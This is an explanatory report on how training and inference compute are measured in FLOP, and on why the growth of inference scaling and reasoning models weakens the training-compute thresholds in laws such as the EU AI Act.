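# The shift from training compute to inference compute and what it does to compute thresholds

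## How training compute and inference compute are counted

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Training compute is all the computation used to set the model's internal numbers, and developers use a great deal of it once, to build the model. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation used to run the finished model, and each question takes a little more of it. For years AI systems improved mainly because developers increased training compute, and lawmakers in the European Union and elsewhere wrote rules around it. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, set in law, above which a model or its developer takes on duties such as testing and reporting. Since 2024 a growing share of the improvement has come from inference scaling, which lets a trained model use more computation on each task without adding to its training compute.

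### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

Training compute and inference compute are both measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A FLOP count measures the amount of work, regardless of how long it takes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) likens it to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which chip makers print on their data sheets, is the car's speed.

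A model's parameters are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that it uses to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers. Many leading models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some blocks of parameters for any given piece of text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active at a time, according to *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Compute depends on the number of active parameters and hardly at all on the total.

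Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token can be a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Epoch AI gives an average of 0.75 words per token for OpenAI's models, so a 400-word page is a little over 500 tokens.

The worked examples below use an invented model, Model A, with 1 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for each token. Its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. These numbers are not unusual. Epoch AI used 100 billion active parameters as a deliberately high guess for GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's main general-purpose model in early 2025.

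### From pre-training to use

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and after every batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not yet follow instructions well.

Post-training refines the pre-trained model. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, or they may use reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task, a test or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters towards those that scored well. Post-training used to take little compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) guess that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta,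 on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, they put post-training at roughly 20% of total training compute. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and its developers used reinforcement learning to teach it to do this.

During deployment, the model's parameters stay fixed. The model reads the user's text, produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it stops. A reasoning model works the same way at each step but takes many more steps. A developer can increase the number further by allowing longer chains of reasoning, running several attempts at once, or letting the model work with tools over many turns. The token budget caps the number of tokens a model may use on a task.

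### The two formulas

For each token it processes, a model multiplies by every active parameter once and adds the result to a running sum. That makes 2 FLOP per active parameter, and one such sweep through the model is a forward pass. Training needs a backward pass as well, which works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass because the software has to compute two things at each layer: the correction to the layer's own parameters, and the error signal to hand back to the layer before. Two plus four is six. With N active parameters, D training tokens and T tokens processed in use, the approximations are:

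Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Inference compute ≈ 2 × N × T

Both rules go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) still derives the same forward and backward costs. For Model A, the rules give the following.

| What Model A does | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^24 |
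| One token of output | 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^11 |
| A 500-token reply | 2 × 10^11 × 500 | 10^14 |
| One attempt of 50 million tokens | 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^7 | 10^19 |
| 45 trillion tokens of output | 2 × 10^11 × 4.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^24 |

Fifty million tokens, or close to 40 million words, is far more than a chatbot normally uses on one problem, but it takes only about a millionth of the compute of the training run. A user can therefore raise the compute on a single task to 100,000 times that of an ordinary reply while barely changing Model A's lifetime compute.

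The last row follows from setting 2 × N × T equal to 6 × N × D. N cancels, which leaves T = 3 × D, so a model of any size has used as much compute for inference as for training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Model A, that is 45 trillion tokens. In early 2025, ChatGPT's users were sending a billion messages a day. If each reply ran to 500 tokens, a generous figure that Epoch AI assumed, a service of that size running on Model A would reach 45 trillion tokens in 90 days.

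"Inference compute" can mean the compute used for a single request or the total used over a model's life, and arguments about thresholds go wrong when people confuse the two. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) notes that a single inference uses a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but that all inferences over a model's life often use far more than training did. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) makes the same distinction and uses the term only for compute per request. How well a model does on a hard task depends on the compute used for that task, while the lifetime total mostly reflects how many customers the model has.

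### What the approximations leave out

The biggest omission from 2 × N is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, whereas 2 × N stays constant. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the attention term because their texts were about a thousand tokens long. In their formula, the ratio of the dropped term to 2 × N is the text length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). For a model of width 10,000, attention adds about 7% to the compute per token at 8,000 tokens and doubles it at 120,000.

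The simple formula's error is small in pre-training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on stretches of about 8,000 tokens, and Erben and colleagues found that the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP where a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. They add that training mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more would require a more detailed formula. Long chains of reasoning also make the simple formula less accurate for inference, though how much less depends on the model's design. In measurements listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the wait for a first token grew with the square of the input length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, but nearly in proportion to it for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Waiting time is only indirect evidence about FLOP, but these measurements suggest that no single correction would fit every current model.

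Caching reduces inference compute. A system that generates text can store its intermediate results for tokens it has already processed, so a long document takes a lot of compute when the user first uploads it and little afterwards. Suppose a model works through a task in 100 turns, each adding 1,000 tokens to the record. It processes 100,000 tokens with a cache, and about 5 million if it has to reread the whole record at each turn. Anyone converting a token budget into FLOP therefore has to know whether the budget counts each token once or every time the model rereads it.

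A FLOP count treats operations in all number formats alike, although chips do roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Erben and colleagues defend this by arguing that models trained with equal FLOP in different formats end up nearly equal in capability. They concede that this would not hold for more radical schemes. For one that shrinks each parameter to a single bit, they suggest the factor of 6 might fall to 0.16. They base that figure on electricity savings rather than a count of operations, so it illustrates the problem but is not a reliable factor for calculating FLOP.

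One can also count compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the fraction of peak speed achieved. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40% of that, would train Model A in 26 days. In inference, chips spend more time waiting for data from memory, and Epoch AI assumes they achieve only about 10% of peak speed, against 30–50% in training. A FLOP of inference therefore takes several times as much chip time as a FLOP of training. At 10% of peak, the 50-million-token attempt needs about 28 chip-hours.

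Erben and colleagues compared the hardware count with the 6 × N × D count for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is harmless in an argument about factors of a thousand or a million, but it can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. The formula puts Model A at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, while a hardware count 1.4 times higher would put it just over, at 1.26 × 10^25.

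### Inference inside the training run

Developers also run models to train them, which makes training compute and inference compute harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, the model must generate attempts before they can be scored, and generating them is inference by any technical definition.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case because more than 99% of its compute went into playing. Erben and colleagues estimate that searching for each move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from that move took 10^11. They would count all of this compute as training, because they include any computation that either directly updates the final model's parameters or produces material that depends on the model's current state. The self-play games meet the second condition because they would have been much less useful to any other model.

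If Model A's developer adds a round of reinforcement learning with 1 trillion tokens of attempts, generating them takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and learning from them takes another 6 × 10^23, which together add about 9% to the training run's compute. With 1.25 trillion tokens, the total would reach 10^25 FLOP. If the developer discards nine attempts in ten and learns only from the tenth, generation takes 20 FLOP per active parameter for each token the model learns from, compared with 6 for the learning itself. An annex to the same study allows developers to leave out work whose outputs never feed into an update, but it is unclear whether the nine discarded attempts qualify for that exemption or count as part of the compute needed to find the tenth.

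Sources disagree on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. Erben and colleagues would exclude it because anyone can store the text and reuse it for other models, much like text written by people. They also note that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that should count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* includes synthetic data generation among the uses of compute that improve a model but that the usual metrics miss, along with distillation, where a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

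Inference during deployment is the clearer case. Erben and colleagues place it outside thresholds aimed at developers because it happens downstream of them. Identical work can therefore be counted differently depending on its purpose. Suppose Model A uses 50 million tokens, or 10^19 FLOP, on a mathematics problem. If a customer asked for the solution, that compute appears in no training total. If the attempt was part of a round of reinforcement learning, the compute counts, along with another 3 × 10^19 FLOP for learning from the attempt. If the developer saves the solution as training text for a successor model, sources disagree on whether the compute counts.

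### Training compute as a proxy

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, because it is fairly easy to measure and moves together with capability, which is harder to measure. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes training compute as a useful proxy until more direct measures of capability mature.

Training compute predicts a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token, more reliably than it predicts dangerous capabilities. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, provided the developer balances model size and data well. Ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%, and this relationship held over many orders of magnitude. But loss doesn't directly measure skill at tasks, and Erben and colleagues judge that compute predicts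 average performance over many tasks only weakly, and performance on an individual task unreliably. A regulator concerned with dangers such as help with a biological weapon needs to know about a few individual tasks, which is a reason to treat a compute threshold as Pistillo and colleagues do, as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

The proxy also depends on comparing models under the same conditions of use. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) scored every model on a single forward pass per prediction, so no model could think for longer than another. Model A has one training figure, 9 × 10^24 FLOP, whether it answers in 500 tokens or works through 50 million, but its performance may differ between the two. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports limited data from one benchmark on which models with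 about a tenth of the training compute matched larger ones by using about ten times the tokens. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) goes further and rejects the idea that training compute determines capability at the frontier, but still keeps thresholds as a first screen.

Those positions do not settle whether a training FLOP threshold still identifies the dangerous models if whoever holds a trained model can get more out of it by running it longer. They also do not settle what the law should count where the threshold fails to identify them.

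## 2020 to mid-2024: Why laws were tied to training compute, and the first evidence against it

The case for regulating by training compute rests on scaling laws, the regular curves that link the size of a training run to loss. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) recounts that Kaplan and colleagues, who published the best-known early scaling laws for language models in 2020, considered model size more important than the amount of training text. Two years later, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, corrected them by showing that, for a given compute budget, a smaller model did better if it trained on much more text. The law became known as Chinchilla, after the team's own model.

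Villalobos and Atkinson write the Chinchilla law as

L = E + A × N^−a + B × D^−b

where L is loss, N is parameters, D is training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that remains however large the model gets. The second term shrinks as the developer adds parameters, and the third shrinks as the developer adds text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer on a fixed budget can have more of one only by giving up some of the other, and one particular split gives the lowest loss. If every developer trains near that split, training compute alone fixes the size of the model, the amount of text and the loss. That is why a single number could seem to tell a regulator so much.

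Loss only loosely predicts capability, and capability only loosely predicts risk. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, and the harm a capable model does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society copes. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, but for these reasons they call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

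### What recommended training compute to regulators

Companies raised the idea of compute thresholds before governments adopted them. Pistillo and colleagues trace it to May 2023, when OpenAI's leaders suggested a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be the best option then available.

The main attraction of training compute was that it can be estimated before training starts. A large training run can need tens of thousands of chips, so the developer settles the model's size and the amount of text well in advance, and anyone with those two numbers can estimate the compute. A regulator can then require the developer to protect the model against theft while it is still in training. Capability tests come too late for that because they need a finished or at least partly trained model.

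Outsiders can also check a developer's training compute. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the customer's code or data.

Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an optimistic chip rental price of $1.80 an hour and leaving out salaries and experiments. This advantage shrinks over time because the computation that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that pace, the $70 million run would cost $7 million after seven years.

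Heim and Koessler add that training compute is hard to game. A developer can tune a model to score lower on a particular test without making it much less useful, but using less training compute with the same methods produces a worse model. This argument holds only if users run the smaller model the same way they would have run the larger one.

### The lines at 10^26 and 10^25

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* points out that the figure was a stopgap. It applied until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions, which the order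 required within 90 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, set a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

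Little is publicly known about how officials chose these exact powers of ten. At the end of 2024, no known model was above the American threshold of 10^26, so it was aimed at models that did not exist yet. About 20 models appeared to be above the European threshold of 10^25, including the leading models already on the market. Heim and Koessler accept that nobody knew how much risk came with a given amount of compute. They describe the choice as one between a low threshold that covers harmless models and a high one that misses dangerous ones.

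California's legislature passed a third version, Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. An earlier draft would also have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so it would have included equally capable models even as better methods reduced the compute needed to train them. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, questioning whether regulation should be based on cost and computation rather than a system's actual risks.

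A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so on that forecast even 10^26 FLOP would be far too low.

### The assumption about how people run models

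Neither the order nor the Act counted inference compute. Both rested on the assumption that every model would use a small and roughly similar amount of it per request, which was reasonable in 2023, when a chatbot usually gave one fairly short answer to each question.

Training compute and compute per answer also used to move together. Villalobos and Atkinson observed that a single inference, which for a language model means one token, usually takes roughly the square root of the training compute. Chinchilla's law suggests this is because training compute grows with the square of the parameter count when a developer increases parameters and training text in equal proportion, while compute per token grows only linearly. As long as models gave one short answer to each question, training compute roughly determined inference compute, so regulators lost little by ignoring the latter.

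A company serving millions of people also has a strong financial reason to use little compute per answer, because it pays for every extra token millions of times over. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded from this in July 2023 that publicly sold models would run near the low end of inference compute, while "substantially more capable versions" would be available to anyone willing to spend more on each request, including the companies themselves.

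### Hooker's objection and the defenders' reply

In July 2024, Sara Hooker, head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. She also noted that no deployed model met the American criteria, which to her meant that the rule rested on a belief about future models and did little about harms from existing ones.

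Part of Hooker's case concerned inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) restates it with three examples: prompting a model to reason in steps, sampling many answers and keeping the best, and letting the model look up documents. Each can change what a model can do without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that some techniques applied after training improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, for under 1% of the cost. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, suggested thresholds that move over time, clearer rules for counting FLOP, and other ways of choosing which models to examine.

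Defenders answered that a threshold is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker that she had misjudged what thresholds are for. They argued that crossing a threshold should lead to evaluations, and that the results should determine which safeguards a developer needs. They compared this with American environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a full risk assessment, and with the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so new dangers would probably show up there first.

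The reply deals well with harmless models above the threshold, since evaluators can find that they are harmless and the developer has lost some time and money. It deals less well with dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the evaluation. Heim and Koessler sensibly want evaluators to try prompting and other enhancements when they test a model, but this helps only with models above the threshold. The disagreement therefore depends on how much extra inference can improve a model below the threshold, and researchers had some numbers on this by the time Hooker wrote.

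### Jones and the board game Hex

The earliest careful measurement came from the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, which learns from self-play as AlphaGo Zero did, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The project took about 500 hours of training on consumer graphics cards. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against each other to rate them with Elo, the system used in chess. He fixed the scale with a program that plays these boards perfectly.

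Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, and each position it examines is a node. During training, every agent searched 64 nodes per move. Jones then tested agents trained for the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 nodes per move. An agent with a tenth of another's training compute needed about 15 times as much search to reach the same rating. More training could replace search only until an agent was down to one node, the minimum.

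Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training and was surprised that the two traded off at nearly equal factors. His explanation was that search has to improve only one move, whereas training has to improve play across every position the agent might meet. This also explains why the same factor means such different amounts of compute. Search for a single move uses so little compute that, for someone who needs only one good move, fifteen times as much is still very little.

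### The exchange rate

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated Jones's experiment and looked at other techniques, including repeated attempts, step-by-step reasoning, and pruning, which removes parameters from a trained model so that it needs less compute to run. They plotted their results with training compute along the bottom and inference compute up the side, where each step on either axis is a factor of ten. Each curve joins the combinations that give equal performance, and it tends to look like an L with a slanting corner.

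The upright arm of the L represents models with too little training, where adding inference no longer makes up for missing training compute. Along the flat arm, inference is already near its minimum, and extra training can hardly reduce it further. In the slanting part between them, one kind of compute can replace the other. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* says that this part often spans a few orders of magnitude. In Hex, it shrank as play improved. For weak agents, a little over 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference replaced one of training, but near perfect play neither could replace the other, because an agent needed both a good network and a deep search.

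From these curves Villalobos and Atkinson estimated an exchange rate for language models. It varies with the task.

| Kind of task | Increase in compute per inference | Cut in training compute at equal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, except those needing specific facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
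| Coding and formal proofs, where checking an answer is cheap | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The first row gives the usual rule of thumb that increasing inference compute by one to two orders of magnitude replaces about one order of magnitude of training compute. The authors based these expected figures on a handful of techniques, and warned that combining techniques usually gives less than the sum of their separate gains. Still, MIRI's 2026 estimate of 1.4 orders of magnitude, from a single benchmark, falls within this range.

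The rule implies that Model A, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, should match a rival trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP on most language tasks if it uses more tokens per answer. If the rival has the same number of active parameters and answers in 500 tokens, Model A should need between 5,000 and 50,000. A 50,000-token answer takes 10^16 FLOP, about a billionth of the compute used to train Model A. Although the two models should perform similarly on those tasks, the rival's training compute is nine times the European threshold and Model A's is just below it.

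Developers can also use more training compute to reduce inference compute, and in 2023 they often had more reason to make this trade than the reverse. Meta trained its early Llama models on far more text than Chinchilla's law recommends, which let smaller models reach the same quality and made them cheaper to run. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could cut inference compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more training compute. A model trained this way is less capable than one trained with the same compute at the recommended split between model size and text, so its training compute overstates its capability.

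### Repeated sampling

The largest numbers in the table come from a very simple technique: ask the model the same question many times. Language models choose each token partly at random, so their attempts differ. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

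1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five hundred give 99.3%. If p is ten times smaller, the model needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, and if p is zero, it never succeeds.

Real tests contain both easy and hard problems, and the mix changes the shape of the gains. The table below shows a made-up test of four problems.

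| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | ~100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

The chance of solving any single problem rises from near zero to near one as compute increases about a hundredfold. The average across problems rises by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase, because each increase makes the next problem solvable.

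*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found much the same pattern in real models. It measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43% with one attempt.

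Weaker models gained even more in relative terms. Google's small Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on a set of competitive programming problems when it had 10,000 attempts. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. Some of that gain is presumably luck, because the researchers checked only the final answer, and a model with 10,000 guesses will get many short numeric answers right by chance. On the programming problems, which are much harder to solve by guessing, every Pythia model scored zero even after 10,000 attempts, so the chance of success on a single attempt (p) was zero or close to it.

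Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39, and one with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. When Brown and colleagues held total inference FLOP equal, the better model size depended on the problem set. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters covered more problems than the 70-billion-parameter version on three of the sets, but the larger model nearly always covered more on competitive programming.

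### Recognising a correct answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt gives the right answer, but that answer still has to be found. With p = 1%, 500 attempts produce about 5 right answers and 495 wrong ones. A computer can sort through them in minutes if the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, or a proof that a computer can check. For an ordinary word problem, it needs another way to choose.

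Brown and colleagues tried the usual selection methods. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, so it discards a correct answer that turns up 1% of the time whenever some mistake is more common. They also used a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. Neither method improved much beyond about 100 attempts. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, going from 100 attempts to 10,000, which takes a hundred times more compute, raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the share of problems that the best selection method got right rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

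Automatic checkers also make mistakes. The researchers found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. In competitive programming, some known correct solutions failed the tests for 35 of 122 problems. Wrong answers that pass become a bigger problem as the number of attempts grows. If a model is right once in 10,000 attempts and the checker accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, then after 10,000 attempts about ten wrong answers and one right answer will have passed.

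For a regulator, how much training compute can be replaced by inference compute therefore depends on the danger in question. An attacker can test hacking code on a copy of the target system and see at once whether it works, but checking a procedure for growing a pathogen takes a laboratory, time and skill, and a failed attempt sets the attacker back. Villalobos and Atkinson doubted that many economically relevant tasks are both easy to check and harmless to fail at, though they thought there might be a few important exceptions.

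### Easy and hard questions

A month after *Large Language Monkeys*, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined when inference is the better use of compute. The researchers tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 questions from MATH. They sampled 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model got them right. Then they compared two ways of using extra compute. In one, the model repeatedly revised its own answer. In the other, it explored many solutions while a second model scored each step.

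Revision worked best on easy questions, because the first attempt was usually on the right track. Harder questions did better with a mix of revision and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the results of plain repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 attempts instead of 256.

The researchers then set the model against one with about 14 times as many parameters that answered each question once. They gave both the same total compute, training and lifetime inference together. If the larger model has M times the parameters, and R is the number of tokens generated over the model's life divided by the number of training tokens, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by

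M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

The second term is the training compute saved by using the smaller model, spread over all its later use. The factor of 3 arises because training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, while inference takes 2. With M = 14, the allowance is about 258 times at R = 0.16, which represents a model that people use little. It falls to 63 times at R = 0.79 and only 16 times at R = 22, because the saving is spread over many more answers.

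On easy and medium questions, or where R was small, the smaller model with extra inference generally did better. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and the larger model was usually better. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not "1-to-1 exchangeable". A later study, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reported that a model with 1 billion parameters could beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH questions if the inference method suited the model and the difficulty of the question. The size gap was much larger in this study, but the evidence still came from mathematics questions with short answers that are easy to mark.

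Comparing models at equal total compute is useful for a developer trying to spend money well. A developer trying to stay under a legal threshold may find extra inference worth paying for even when a larger model would be more efficient, because the law counts only training compute. For that developer, the results on the hardest questions matter most, since they show where extra inference stops helping, almost regardless of how much is used. "Hard" meant hard for the particular model being tested, and a better-trained model would have found some of the same questions easy, so training still determined which problems extra inference could help solve.

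The study may have overstated the benefits of inference compute, because it left out the compute needed to sort the questions by difficulty, which was considerable at 2,048 answers each. It may also have understated them. Snell and colleagues had to train PaLM 2 specially to revise its answers and to judge individual steps, because even strong models of the time did these things badly when simply asked. They expected developers to train later models for such skills directly.

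## September 2024 to the end of 2025: Reasoning models and where their gains came from

Snell and colleagues had to train their model specially before it could make good use of extra inference. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first well-known reasoning model, for which it had done something similar on a much larger scale. Other leading developers soon followed. Reasoning models get extra training and write much longer answers. Since compute thresholds count only the training, regulators need to know how much of the improvement came from training and how much from the longer answers.

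### Why earlier models gained little from thinking longer

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can use more computation on a question only by writing more tokens. By 2022, researchers had found that models often answered better when asked to reason step by step. But the models' reasoning was short and they rarely checked it, probably because pre-training had taught them to imitate published text, which seldom includes false starts. A model that made an early mistake usually built on it, so extra tokens took it further from the correct answer.

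Majority voting helped somewhat before its gains levelled off. It raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026). Voting helped less on harder problems. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of problems with one answer per problem and 13.4% with the majority of 64, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). o1 solved 74% with one answer per problem.

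### How reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1. The clearest public example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek took the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3 and went straight to reinforcement learning, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Training repeated these steps thousands of times:

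1. The software gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a programming task with tests.
2. The model writes 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning followed by an answer.
3. Fixed rules score each attempt. It earns a reward for a correct answer and for keeping to the required format.
4. The software compares each score with the average for the group. It then adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become slightly more likely and those in below-average attempts slightly less likely.

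The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Reasoning training therefore works only if pre-training has made the model able to succeed occasionally.

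An attempt is more likely to end in the right answer if the model happens to check a step or switch to another approach. Training makes these habits more common, so answers grow longer even though none of these rules rewards length. The Stanford slides show R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length rising together. According to Epoch AI, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps. OpenAI says o1 also learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and switch methods when stuck.

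ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a reasoning test, speculated in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3, o1's successor, searched through many possible chains of reasoning with the help of a separate evaluator model. It also thought such a system depended on reasoning examples written by people. *o1 a technical primer* describes o1 as exploring alternatives within its own text, without an explicit search algorithm. R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason this way without human-written examples, a point also made in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), but it doesn't settle how OpenAI's models work.

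R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For the finished model, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then ran reinforcement learning. Next it had the model generate many answers, kept the best, and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 training examples. Finally, it ran another round of reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

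### The two curves for o1

OpenAI's announcement included two charts showing that o1's accuracy on AIME rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time the finished model spent thinking. Compute was on a logarithmic scale in both charts and the lines were nearly straight, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points.

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much compute o1 used. Repeated sampling also produces a straight line on such a chart when a test mixes easy and hard problems, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the chart alone cannot separate o1's thinking from brute force. The comparison with GPT-4o is better evidence of a difference, since 64 answers from the older model did far worse than one answer from o1.

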